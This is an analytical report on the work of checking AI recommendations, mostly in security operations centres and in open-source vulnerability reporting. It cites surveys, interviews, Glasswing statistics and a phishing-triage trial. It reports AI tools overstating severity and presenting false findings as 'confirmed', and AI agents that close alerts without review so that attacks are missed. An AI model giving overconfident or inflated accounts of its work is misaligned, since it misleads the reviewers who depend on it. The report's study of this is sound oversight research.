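# The work of checking AI recommendations in security and other professions

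## What does checking an AI recommendation involve?

An AI recommendation is a judgment or action that an AI system proposes and a person may accept, change or reject. Examples include advice to close a security alert, a suggested diagnosis and a proposed change to a program. The reviewer is the professional who judges the recommendation before it takes effect, and is usually also responsible for the result. Checking means finding out whether the recommendation is right before relying on it.

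Security teams are a good case to study because they make the same kind of decision many times a day. A security operations centre (SOC) monitors an organisation's systems and investigates signs of attack. Its detection software compares activity with a large set of rules and raises an alert when a rule matches. Many of the rules are deliberately broad, so most alerts have harmless causes. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) puts the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. In alert triage, first-line ("tier-1") analysts either close an alert or escalate it to colleagues for deeper investigation. A closed alert may never be reviewed again.

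### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an alert shows that a computer at a university has exchanged data with a suspicious internet address. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how an analyst investigates such an alert by hand. It draws on a fourteen-month field study in which two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts in a university security operations center (SOC). The analyst first looks up the outside address in several threat-intelligence services, which keep records of addresses and files linked to known attacks. The analyst then searches the SOC's central log system to find which internal address was in contact with the outside one around the time of the alert. A third tool matches that internal address to a device, and a fourth matches the device to a person. Each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, so the analyst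 spends much of a shift copying values between tools and waiting for results. Deciding whether the evidence points to an intrusion takes a small fraction of the time. The analyst then writes a report and closes or escalates the ticket.

An AI agent, here a program built on a large language model that can run searches by itself, takes over the lookups and gives the analyst a nearly finished case. One such product takes an average of 60 seconds to provide a verdict (true or false positive), a confidence level, an explanation, a timeline of the investigation and suggested next steps, according to Google's documentation, *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*. The agent in the university SOC drafts the report. Suppose its draft traces the traffic to a routine software update on a lecturer's laptop and recommends closing the alert.

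The analyst first decides whether to check the draft and how thoroughly, a step that did not exist before. If the draft is to be checked, the second step is to gather evidence, now to test whether the draft is right rather than to find out what happened. The analyst might reopen the log search to see that it covered the right hour, or confirm that the laptop held that internal address at that minute. The third step is to judge whether the evidence supports the update explanation and whether anything that could contradict it is missing. An empty search result is weak reassurance because, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, it shows only that this particular search found nothing.

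The fourth step is to correct any errors, which can mean rerunning a search, rewriting part of the report or reversing the verdict. In Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, an analyst who disagrees picks a new classification and can enter a reason, which the system keeps for audit. The last step is to sign. In the university SOC, a human analyst closes the ticket and, as Banstola and colleagues stress, is responsible even when the AI supplied wrong information.

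The AI removed most of the lookups, the copying and the first draft. The analyst now has to decide whether to check the AI's account and, if so, compare it with the evidence. The analyst still makes the judgment and signs it. They gather less evidence than before if they repeat only one or two of the four lookups, but just as much if they repeat all four.

Products differ in whether a person checks a recommendation before or after it takes effect. Microsoft's triage agent resolves an alert by itself when it classifies the alert as a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it finds a threat. Analysts therefore see the threat findings in their normal work, but to check a false-alarm verdict they have to look up an alert that is already resolved. By contrast, Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation* describes a semi-automatic setting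 that keeps the response to a "suspicious" finding pending until a person approves or rejects it.

### Trusting an output and validating it

Deciding whether to check an AI recommendation means deciding how much to trust the system on that type of case. An analyst can do this without opening a log, by considering the agent's record on update traffic, its stated confidence and the harm a mistake could do on that machine. Validation, which is easily confused with this decision, tests a single output against evidence. Reviewers often trust outputs that nobody has validated, and validation can show that an output is correct even when the system has earned little trust.

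*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, observes that if a tool gives no confidence signal, a reviewer has no basis for checking only some of its output. But a confidence signal can also mislead. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), the cognitive engineer David Woods noted that the likelihood values attached to a machine's answers usually only rank them, while the display often presents them as if the distances between them had meaning. "High confidence" on the laptop alert ranks it above a "medium" one but doesn't show how many of a hundred such verdicts are wrong.

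Validation can take a lot of work or a little. One plausible strategy, which Woods also discusses, is for reviewers to work out their own answer and compare it with the machine's. In the laptop case, that means repeating the whole investigation, so the agent saves no work. Any check that takes less work depends on verifiability, which is how easily a reviewer can confirm an output without redoing the work. A draft that shows the log entry beside the claim it supports is more verifiable than one that only states the claim.

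*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026), a commentary on AI in research, argues that the length of an AI output is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. A brief answer may rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be simple to assess. The effort depends instead on how new the contribution is, what evidence is available, how much the reviewer knows and how much depends on the result. In security, for example, checking a recommendation as short as "Close this alert" can mean looking for evidence in four different systems. Length does matter to some extent in programming, where a programmer can accept or discard a single completed line at a glance, but a chat assistant may return whole test suites with many places for an error.

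Celik and Al-Hashimi also use the term *verification debt* for validation work still outstanding on a claim that people have already begun to rely on. If the analyst closes the laptop alert without checking it, and a colleague closes next week's alert from the same laptop citing the first, any error in the first decision carries over to the second.

### How a recommendation can be wrong

A false positive is a harmless case flagged as a problem. If the agent escalates the lecturer's software update, for example, it wastes a colleague's time. A false negative is a real problem judged harmless. If the apparent update is an intruder copying files and the agent recommends closing the alert, the attack may continue undetected.

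In security products, a "false positive" is an alert from a detection rule that fired on something harmless. When an AI agent wrongly labels an alert a false positive, the agent's own error is a false negative. Many harmless alerts also involve no fault in the rule. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on an AI triage system, separates "benign positives", where the behaviour is suspicious but expected, from false positives, which come from a flawed rule or bad data. An administrator running a scanning tool at night is a benign positive in one organisation and an emergency in another, so a reviewer often needs local knowledge to tell whether the AI is right.

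Two more terms describe how errors add up. The error rate is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. An escaped error is one that passes review and takes effect. Invented numbers make the difference plain. Take 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks:

| | AI recommends closing | AI recommends escalating |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (990) | 940 | 50 false positives |
| Real attack (10) | 3 false negatives | 7 |

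The agent makes 53 errors in 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 5.3%. Fifty are needless escalations and three are attacks it wrongly recommends closing. If a reviewer reads every recommendation, reverses 40 of the needless escalations and catches one of the wrong closures, 12 errors remain, including two missed attacks. An agent that recommended closing everything would have an error rate of only 1%, but it would miss every attack. An error rate therefore means little unless one knows how many of the errors are missed attacks and how many are needless escalations.

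Only three of the 943 recommended closures in the table are wrong, so a reviewer who reads them in order will go through more than three hundred, on average, for each mistake.

### Why checking differs from making

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an opinion article that the Kansas Press Association republished, Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated decision aids at Georgia Tech, argues that checking is not a lighter version of doing the work. People who make something generally know when it is done, or at least good enough. A person checking doesn't know in advance whether there is an error, what it would look like or where to look for it, and so has no obvious point at which to stop. The analyst who investigates the laptop by hand is finished once the traffic has an owner and an explanation, but the analyst who checks the agent's draft can confirm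 the device, the hour and the owner and still wonder about a log that nobody searched.

Feigh adds that checking takes time and can be demotivating. A reviewer who finds an error has to correct it and then check the correction. An hour of checking may also show only that nothing was wrong, without the visible progress that comes from making something. Feigh compares the job to supervising a very fast and polished intern who hands in good and bad work in "the same confident voice" and bears no responsibility for the consequences.

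In software engineering, *Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) defines the "oversight burden" as the total effort of reviewing, validating and repairing an AI tool's output and integrating it into a system suitable for real use. This includes time spent on inspection, the search for subtle errors and the mental effort of confirming that something is correct. The paper treats cognitive overload, the strain of sifting through large numbers of suggestions, as a separate problem. It synthesises eight sources, of which one is academic and seven are blogs, LinkedIn posts and similar writing by practitioners. The definition is useful, but the paper provides no evidence about how large the burden is. It reports no measurements, and its graph of burden against productivity is an illustration without data.

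In professions that handle recommendations as well as drafts, the oversight burden has to include the effort of deciding whether to trust an output at the start of a review and answering for it afterwards. Checking time covers only the minutes a reviewer spends looking for errors, not the time needed to repair them. If an analyst spends two minutes checking the laptop draft, finds that it names the wrong device, and needs another twenty to correct the case, the two minutes of checking time badly understate the burden.

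### Bainbridge and Woods

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the core of this problem in factories and aircraft long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) starts from designers who see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove that person from the system. They automate what they can, leaving the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine. The more serious irony is that the company installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot follow each decision as it happens. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task" because the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and has no clear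 basis for doing so if human judgment was not adequate for the task to begin with.

Bainbridge also points out that people stop watching closely when a system has run acceptably for a long time. Automation takes away the easy parts of a job, she adds, which can make the hard parts harder because the operator gets less practice and understands less of what is happening when something fails. Both points apply to the SOC, where an analyst who no longer traces devices by hand may be slower to notice that the agent has traced the wrong one.

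The parallel is limited because Bainbridge's operators had to keep up with a physical process in real time, whereas a security analyst can usually pause and read the agent's searches. The agent also may not do the job better than the analyst. If the analyst can pause to read the searches, or if the agent is no better at the job, checking is hard but not impossible.

Woods, then at Westinghouse, imagined a computer consultant whose designers aim for answers that are usually correct. The human gathers data for it, receives its solutions and filters out the bad ones. The agents of 2026 gather their own data, which leaves the human with the filtering. The human formally has the authority to overrule the machine and is responsible for the outcome. But Woods argued that this authority is doubtful in practice, because the human can only accept or reject the solution, which creates a double bind.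 Some users reject everything, finding or inventing reasons to call the machine unreliable. Others stop overruling it altogether, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Woods contrasts this with referring a case to a human specialist, who generally takes on both authority and responsibility. A junior analyst who doubts the laptop verdict faces the double bind Woods describes. The analyst can escalate, which means contradicting the system and perhaps wasting a senior colleague's evening, or close the alert and take responsibility for a conclusion the analyst did not reach.

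The second way out of the bind is close to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to treat its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, without enough independent checking. For example, an analyst might read "false positive, high confidence" and close the alert without looking at the device name, or assume the logs are complete because the draft mentions no gap.

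Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right on the kind of case at hand. If the agent is almost always right about software updates and often wrong about logins from abroad, a calibrated analyst skims its recommendations on updates and examines those on logins closely. Woods suggested measuring a reviewer by two quantities from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Sensitivity is the ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the reviewer demands before accepting or rejecting a solution, given how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A reviewer can have a strict criterion for accepting solutions without having high sensitivity. For example, an analyst who rejects every recommendation lets no error through but has shown no skill at telling good advice from bad.

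Calibration also requires feedback, which triage provides unevenly. When an analyst escalates an alert needlessly, a colleague soon reports that there was nothing to find. But a wrongly closed alert may get no further review, so an analyst who agreed with the agent to close it may never learn that they both missed an attack.

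## How has AI changed the workload of security teams?

Most security professionals who use AI now spend more time than a year ago deciding whether to trust its recommendations and checking what it produces. The surveys behind that finding measured how many people spend more time on this work, not how many hours it takes, so they don't show whether the total workload has grown or shrunk. The effect on workload is clearer for open-source software maintainers, whom security teams depend on. AI tools now find flaws in their code much faster than the maintainers can confirm and fix them.

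### The false-alarm load before language models

Checking a machine's claims was already a large part of SOC work before language models reached analysts' tools, because every alert is such a claim. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes that earlier work, citing a 2022 study of 21 SOC practitioners by Alahmadi and colleagues, among other studies. Analysts spent much of their time confirming by hand that alerts were false, which made them more likely to overlook a real attack. Security engineers, who build and maintain the detection systems, kept adjusting rules to reduce false alarms and had less time for larger improvements. The volume of false alarms also contributed to burnout.

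Thurner and colleagues mention one earlier study whose participants complained that managers watched metrics while analysts wanted usable tools. Those participants did not regard false positives as the main problem.

Older machine-learning products did little to reduce security teams' workload. Practitioners were slow to adopt them, partly because their alarms were unreliable, and unreliable alarms create more work. Language models were instead offered as a way to judge existing alerts. An analyst who uses one this way has two machine judgements about the same event, one from the detection rule and one from the AI agent, and may have to check both.

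### More time on judging AI output

The most direct evidence on working time comes from a May 2026 survey by ISC2, a membership organisation that certifies security professionals (ISC2, 2026). Of the 856 professionals surveyed, all of whom use AI in their jobs, 65% said they had spent more time over the previous year deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63% said they had spent more time reviewing or validating AI outputs.

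AI does not appear to be taking over the older work overall. Hands-on tasks took less time for 35% of participants, more for 32% and the same for 33%. ISC2 found a similar spread for overseeing security systems and procedures, on which 39% spent more time, 30% less and 31% the same. The only clear drop was in work without AI assistance, on which 48% now spend less time, but they may be doing the same tasks with AI tools.

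None of these percentages measures an amount of work. In a team of ten, six analysts might each spend ten extra minutes a day checking AI output while the other four save two hours each. A survey would show that 60% spend more time on checking, yet the team would gain seven hours a day. If the six each spent two extra hours instead, the team would lose four hours a day, but the survey result would be the same.

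Any checking counts as an increase for an analyst who first got an AI tool halfway through the year, because they had no AI output to validate before then. Some of the 63% therefore reflects the spread of AI rather than a growing burden on each user. Participants also estimated their own time from memory, and the survey excluded anyone who had tried AI and given it up.

Scott Beale, ISC2's chief executive, reads the results as a shift toward "higher-value work", which he says includes validating findings. But participants reported only where their time went, not whether the new work was more valuable. ISC2 also sells certificates of human expertise, so it has some interest in concluding that human judgment matters more than ever.

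### Stress and accountability

AI lowered work-related stress for 48% of ISC2's participants, raised it for 32% and made no difference for 21%. Among those whose stress rose, 76% spent more time deciding when to trust AI recommendations and 74% spent more time reviewing and validating outputs. Both figures were 57% among those whose stress fell.

Checking may cause stress, but anxious people may also check more, or a bad tool may cause both. The survey offers some support for each explanation, but it can't separate them because it was taken only once. Participants under more stress were more likely to worry about over-reliance on AI (71% against 56%) and about undetected errors that spread quickly (70% against 57%). They were also more likely to say that they often had to act on AI outputs without fully understanding how the system had produced them (34% against 23%).

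Most participants whose stress fell (57%) were also spending more time on checking. By ISC2's percentages, that is about 230 people, compared with about 210 whose checking and stress both increased. Many people can evidently bear the extra checking, perhaps because AI has taken over work they found worse.

ISC2 also asked who is held accountable when an action that AI recommended turns out badly. Half of participants said their organisation ultimately holds the human decision-maker accountable, and 21% said it depends on how serious the matter is. Another 10% described accountability as ambiguous, and 8% saw no clear owner. These answers describe what organisations do in practice, which may differ from legal responsibility.

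At the same time, 24% said their employer often or very often expects them to act on AI security outputs without fully understanding where the outputs came from, and another 40% said this sometimes happens. This resembles the double bind Woods described in 1985, in which a person is responsible for a conclusion but has little basis for overruling it.

ISC2 reports that 89% of participants have met at least one AI recommendation that led to a wrong outcome at their organisation. This is not an error rate, because an analyst who has seen one bad recommendation among 50,000 counts the same as one who sees ten a day. The figure comes from the question on accountability, and ISC2 appears to have reached it by subtraction. Just over 10% of participants answered that they had not met such a case, and the other four answers add up to 89%. Someone who had never seen a failure, but knew who would take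 the blame for one, could have picked any of those four, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

### Junior jobs

Beginners have long done alert triage, log analysis and report writing, and AI tools now do much of this work. In the ISC2 survey, 56% of respondents said that AI had reduced the need for entry-level positions over the past year, 12% said it had increased the need, 19% saw little or no effect, and 13% were unsure. Yet 53% believed that AI is creating new types of entry-level role. Both can be true if the new roles are fewer or different, but ISC2 collected opinions rather than counts of vacancies, so the survey can't establish how many jobs have been lost.

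Participants split almost evenly on whether AI has reduced hands-on learning at work, with 37% saying it has and 36% saying it has not. A majority (62%) disagreed that AI has reduced the need for foundational skills.

Some practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues argued that only experts can reliably spot errors in a language model's output, although others thought junior staff had the most to gain from it. At one security operations center, junior analysts now take their questions to a searchable AI knowledge base instead of senior colleagues, which gives the senior staff more time for other work. But juniors who learn this way may not become experts who can tell when the answers are wrong, and one analyst feared a generation that could not function without the tools.

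### How often AI misleads teams

Two surveys by the SANS Institute, a company that trains security staff, include some of the information ISC2 left out. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on 444 people who work in monitoring or security operations. Of these, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as a defined part of SOC operations and 43% outside any defined workflow.

Crowley argues that most of this use lacks consistent validation, and that an analyst who trusts a bad tool is more dangerous than the tool. For these percentages, respondents reported only whether AI was a defined part of operations. A team can check AI output carefully without a written procedure, or have a procedure that nobody follows. The 43% is good evidence that many SOCs have not decided who checks what, but it doesn't measure how much checking they do.

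The second survey comes closer to the errors themselves. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, covers 536 security and IT practitioners whose organisations use AI or plan to. They estimated how many times in the past twelve months an AI security tool had given guidance that led their team in the wrong direction:

| Times misled in twelve months | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
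| 1 to 5 | 23% |
| 6 to 10 | 20% |
| 11 to 20 | 13% |
| More than 20 | 9% |
| Unknown, or no use of AI | 4% |

About two-thirds had been misled at least once. Bromiley concludes that many teams which adopted AI to cut their workload have "picked up a new error-checking workload alongside the old one". This is plausible and agrees with ISC2's finding on validation time, but the table does not measure that workload. An error that a reviewer catches in time has probably not misled anyone, so the count mostly leaves out the work of catching errors.

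The figures also look low. More than half of respondents remembered five or fewer cases in a year, although a large SOC may receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. AI may rarely mislead these teams, or they may rarely find out when it does. Only 25% of respondents track recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught, while 45% track savings in time and cost. A team that does not measure recall may not learn of a missed attack until the damage appears.

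Bromiley also reports that 63% saw significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025. Active use of AI in security strategy rose from 50% to 78% over the same period, so more people could notice failures. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor quoted in the report, thinks this explains the increase and doubts that the AI has become worse.

ISC2's 89% doesn't conflict with the two-thirds in the SANS survey, because ISC2 asked about the whole organisation with no time limit, while SANS asked about one team over one year.

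Security vendors paid for both SANS surveys. SANS (2026) lists 14 sponsors of the AI survey, including Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Swimlane. Bromiley works for another vendor, Prophet Security. One copy of the SOC survey lists Horizon3.ai as its sponsor, while Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* page lists Dataminr. Swimlane's *2026 SANS Security Operations Center (SOC) Survey* page offers the report to customers as a guide to the gaps that "AI-powered automation is built to close".

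Both reports argue, roughly, that AI is everywhere and that readers need help to control it. The sponsors gain if readers believe this, which is a reason for caution about the adoption figures and the recommendations. It is harder to see why a sponsor would want to exaggerate how often AI products mislead their users.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

The surveys show a change in how people spend their time, while Thurner and colleagues studied what worries them. They held 25 interviews between January 2025 and April 2026 with analysts, engineers, managers and red-team specialists, who test defences by attacking them. The participants came from 17 organisations, and all had experience with language models. The sessions averaged 79 minutes. Participants listed possible uses, ranked them by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design.

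Most participants valued language models for repetitive reading and writing, such as drafting incident reports and summarising threat intelligence. One participant's SOC was testing automatic report text when interviewed and later adopted it for regular use. A majority did not want a model to make core decisions about detection or incident analysis, but some SOCs had already automated more than reading and writing. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had automated the triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two places too far apart for the time between logins.

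In almost every interview, participants rated over-reliance highest of the five risks the researchers put to them, mainly because it leads to false negatives, which they considered particularly hazardous in a SOC. The same security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A manager explained that over-reliance could develop when a model works well. Analysts skip one review because it is easier, then another, until the model is making decisions that nobody has assigned to it.

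A majority of participants thought that models should therefore lean towards false positives and leave the final verification to people. This is a reasonable preference. A model that escalates more doubtful cases will catch more attacks, but it will also send analysts more harmless alerts to clear, which restores part of the workload it was meant to remove. Models also still raise ordinary false alarms. One participant's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft.

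Interviews of this kind can show what practitioners fear and why, but not how many attacks they have missed. Thurner and colleagues note that their volunteers may be unusually interested in language models, and that most came from Western Europe. The researchers presented over-reliance as a ready-made risk, which may have made it seem more important, though participants had raised concerns of their own before that stage. Some of the interviews took place in early 2025 and describe weaker models than those now in use. Even so, the worry is well placed if most teams are like Bromiley's respondents, only a quarter of whom track the error that practitioners fear most.

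Some of the strain comes from tools that don't fit the job. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two doctoral researchers who spent six months inside a multinational company's SOC. They learned the work, then built AI tools with the analysts for tracing the root cause of incidents, finding devices and writing database queries. The analysts were sceptical at first, but they saw repeated demonstrations, asked for changes and came to use the tools regularly. Most SOCs don't have two extra people for half a year, and one company is a small sample. But the case suggests that, with enough effort, SOCs can close the gap Crowley found between using AI and building it into the work.

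### AI-found flaws and the people who must check them

AI also searches software for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. People outside the organisation that runs the AI often have to check the findings. For open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, those people are the maintainers, many of them volunteers, who decide what to change in the code. A vulnerability report from an AI system is a recommendation to fix something, and the maintainer has to work out whether the flaw is real, whether an attacker could reach it, whether somebody has already reported it and whether it matters for security.

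Maintainers have to spend time checking whether a reported flaw exists. If it doesn't, they can close the report, but a valid report also requires someone to write a fix, test it, release it and warn users. Better AI reduces the number of false reports. It can also increase the total work, because each valid report requires a fix.

According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), maintainers used to receive "mostly slop" from language models and now receive high-quality bug reports. Anthropic makes the Claude models that produce many of these reports, so it has a stake in that description. But the models have clearly improved. Anthropic reports that the best results on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

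The largest public record of what happens next comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's public dashboard counts the flaws that it has reported to open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, preserved the totals for 22 May. Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November:

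| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number still open tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Some of these flaws, such as duplicates, will never need a patch, so the real backlog is smaller, but it is still growing.

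Other counts of the same project look much worse. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who used Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger lists 7,349 of the 37,966 candidate flaws found so far. Removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries leaves 5,276. Of these, 217 are marked as fixed, 4,866 more have gone to maintainers, and 193 are waiting to be sent.

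The two counts of fixes, 217 and 629, differ mostly because they define a fix differently. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that Anthropic's larger figure includes every flaw for which a maintainer has published a fix, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. The 217 are those also marked "fixed" in the ledger. Glasswing's success rate is 0.6% if 217 is divided by all candidates, 4% if it is divided by the remaining ledger entries, and 12% on the dashboard's count. The 12% figure is the fairest guide to how maintainers are coping, since they cannot fix a flaw that nobody has told them about.

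### Valid reports that still cost time

Accuracy figures for AI-found flaws need similar care. Anthropic reports a true-positive rate of 94.2%, the share of reviewed findings that were valid. As Cornelißen points out, this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms have checked, about 17% of the total. It also counts duplicates as valid, along with flaws that maintainers choose not to fix. That is a defensible way to judge the model, since the flaws are real, but maintainers still have to read and close each duplicate report.

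Duplicate findings have multiplied as the review queue has grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows them rising from 2 in early September to more than 1,600 in November. Slow review creates more reports to check, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will report or fix the flaw first.

Severity ratings should help maintainers decide what to look at first. Garrity's earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. When nine in ten reports are rated critical or high, the ratings give maintainers almost no help in ordering them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and promotes its own products alongside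 these analyses, which may explain their sharp tone, but Cornelißen checked its individual counts for November against Anthropic's and found them correct.

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In the spring he received five findings that Anthropic's Mythos model presented as confirmed. Hours of checking showed that three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. By November he had received 45 reports through Glasswing, according to Poireault. By VulnCheck's count, curl had published 34 of them. It had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine.

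So curl rejected about three-quarters of the reports it had decided on. That is far from Anthropic's 94.2%, and it shows that projects still receive worthless reports. It doesn't refute Anthropic's figure, which describes other findings across hundreds of projects, but it does mean that maintainers can infer little from an average about the next report on their own code.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has required people who find flaws of low or medium severity to post them in its public issue tracker, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Only high and critical flaws stay private until they are fixed. The post describes the change as a way to survive an "avalanche" of reports, and says curl could quickly rate over 90% of recent years' submissions below high severity. Handling these reports in public also lets other people share the work. A follow-up post, *Scrutinize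 our assessments*, invites outsiders to comment on open reports, propose changes and review the advisories.

Anthropic, which reports flaws to maintainers, faces the same shortage of reviewers. By October it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and it describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that lets maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves. Poireault notes that Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything. These maintainers may well prefer early warning to silence, but the checking has still moved from a well-funded company to people with less time for it.

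A sender can instead check findings before reporting them. Cornelißen's own project, KIberschutz, also uses AI to look for flaws in open-source code, but its staff verify each finding and attach evidence that the maintainer can follow. By its own count, the project has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of those findings. KIberschutz is far smaller than Glasswing, and maintainers may have fixed a larger share because they received fewer reports. But someone has to check each finding, and a sender who already has the evidence can usually do it faster than a maintainer who starts from nothing.

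When a flaw is fixed, security teams have to assess and install the patch. In a May update, Anthropic reported that a recent release from Palo Alto Networks, one of the companies working with its models, contained over five times as many patches as usual. It also reported that Microsoft expected the number of its patches to keep growing. Participants in the ISC2 survey called for faster, near-continuous patching. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Security teams therefore have to work out which of a growing number of patches are urgent, often with the help of another AI recommendation.

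## Do AI recommendations make security analysts faster or more accurate?

Randomised trials show that AI help can make analysts faster and reduce their false alarms. In the one trial that planted errors in the AI's output, analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed more attacks than analysts working without AI. In working security operations centres, analysts keep most of what the AI writes and say it saves them time, but the field studies did not check whether their decisions were right.

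### A trial with phishing reports

Many organisations ask staff to report suspicious emails. Analysts then separate phishing, which tries to trick people into giving away passwords or money, from newsletters and other harmless messages. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent built for this job. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside Microsoft.

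Each analyst judged a queue of 25 emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Each email came with a folder of evidence, including screenshots of the message and of the pages it linked to. Analysts who finished in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. A correct verdict scored four points if the email was malicious and one point if it was harmless, because a missed attack is usually worse than a false alarm.

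Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "blind" group (59) had a queue that began with the emails the agent judged malicious, but nobody told them so.
- The "aware" group (56) had the same order and also saw the agent's verdict and a short reason for it.

Comparing the control and blind groups shows the effect of sorting the queue, and comparing the blind and aware groups shows the effect of seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons.

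The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes for analysts to catch, reversing the agent's verdict on some emails and attaching a plausible reason. Every queue contained one harmless email labeled malicious and one malicious email labeled harmless. As a result, four of the agent's five "malicious" verdicts and 19 of its 20 "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Bono told the aware group to expect this accuracy, which is close to what Microsoft measures on large samples of real email.

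When analysts worked through the whole queue, AI did not clearly save time. The aware group took about 50 minutes and the control group 57, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.471). Bono's table labels these times as seconds, but they must be minutes, because two seconds is too short to open a folder and judge an email. The aware group spent 53% longer than the control group on each malicious email and somewhat less time on each harmless one, although the second difference was not statistically significant.

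### Accuracy when the agent was right and wrong

The effect on accuracy depended on what the agent had advised:

| Emails in each queue | Control group correct | Aware group correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 malicious, agent right | 82% | 88% |
| 19 harmless, agent right | 65% | 86% |
| 1 harmless, agent calls it malicious | 52% | 46% |
| 1 malicious, agent calls it harmless | 83% | 54% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. Analysts who saw the agent's advice correctly cleared many more harmless emails. But when the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of them missed it, compared with 17% of the control group. They did so even though Bono had told them that one in twenty of these verdicts would be wrong. The practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues feared this failure most.

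These rates mean that, on average, the control group judged about 17 of the 25 emails correctly and the aware group about 21. Nearly all of that gain came from having fewer false alarms, about three instead of seven. Both groups caught about four of the five malicious emails.

The agent alone would have scored 23 and also caught four of the five attacks. Analysts in the aware group caught the attack it missed about half the time, but they also rejected about one in eight of its correct warnings. These effects cancelled out, so human review did not increase the number of attacks caught in this trial, and it added false alarms.

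Real analysts may do better than the participants, who were judging another company's mail and could not know which senders and newsletters were normal there. This probably helps explain why the control group misjudged a third of the harmless emails. An analyst inside the company could also ask the recipient.

Bono concludes that analysts did not "rubber-stamp" the agent's malicious verdicts, because the aware group accepted its false alarms only slightly more often than the control group made the same mistake (54% versus 48%). The extra time they spent on malicious emails supports this. But each person saw only one planted false alarm, so the estimate is rough, and the data would also fit an increase of about 25 percentage points or a decrease.

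Bono does not publish separate accuracy or time figures for the blind group, which makes the rise in missed attacks harder to explain. Analysts in the aware group saw the verdict "not malicious" beside the malicious email, but they also reached that email late in the queue, among 19 harmless ones. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, so its results would show how much of the rise came from the verdict.

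### The resolve-benign rule

In Microsoft's product, the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless, so people see only those it classifies as malicious. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol. Nobody in the trial worked this way, so Bono calculated the result by combining the aware group's decisions on the emails the agent flagged with the agent's classifications of the rest.

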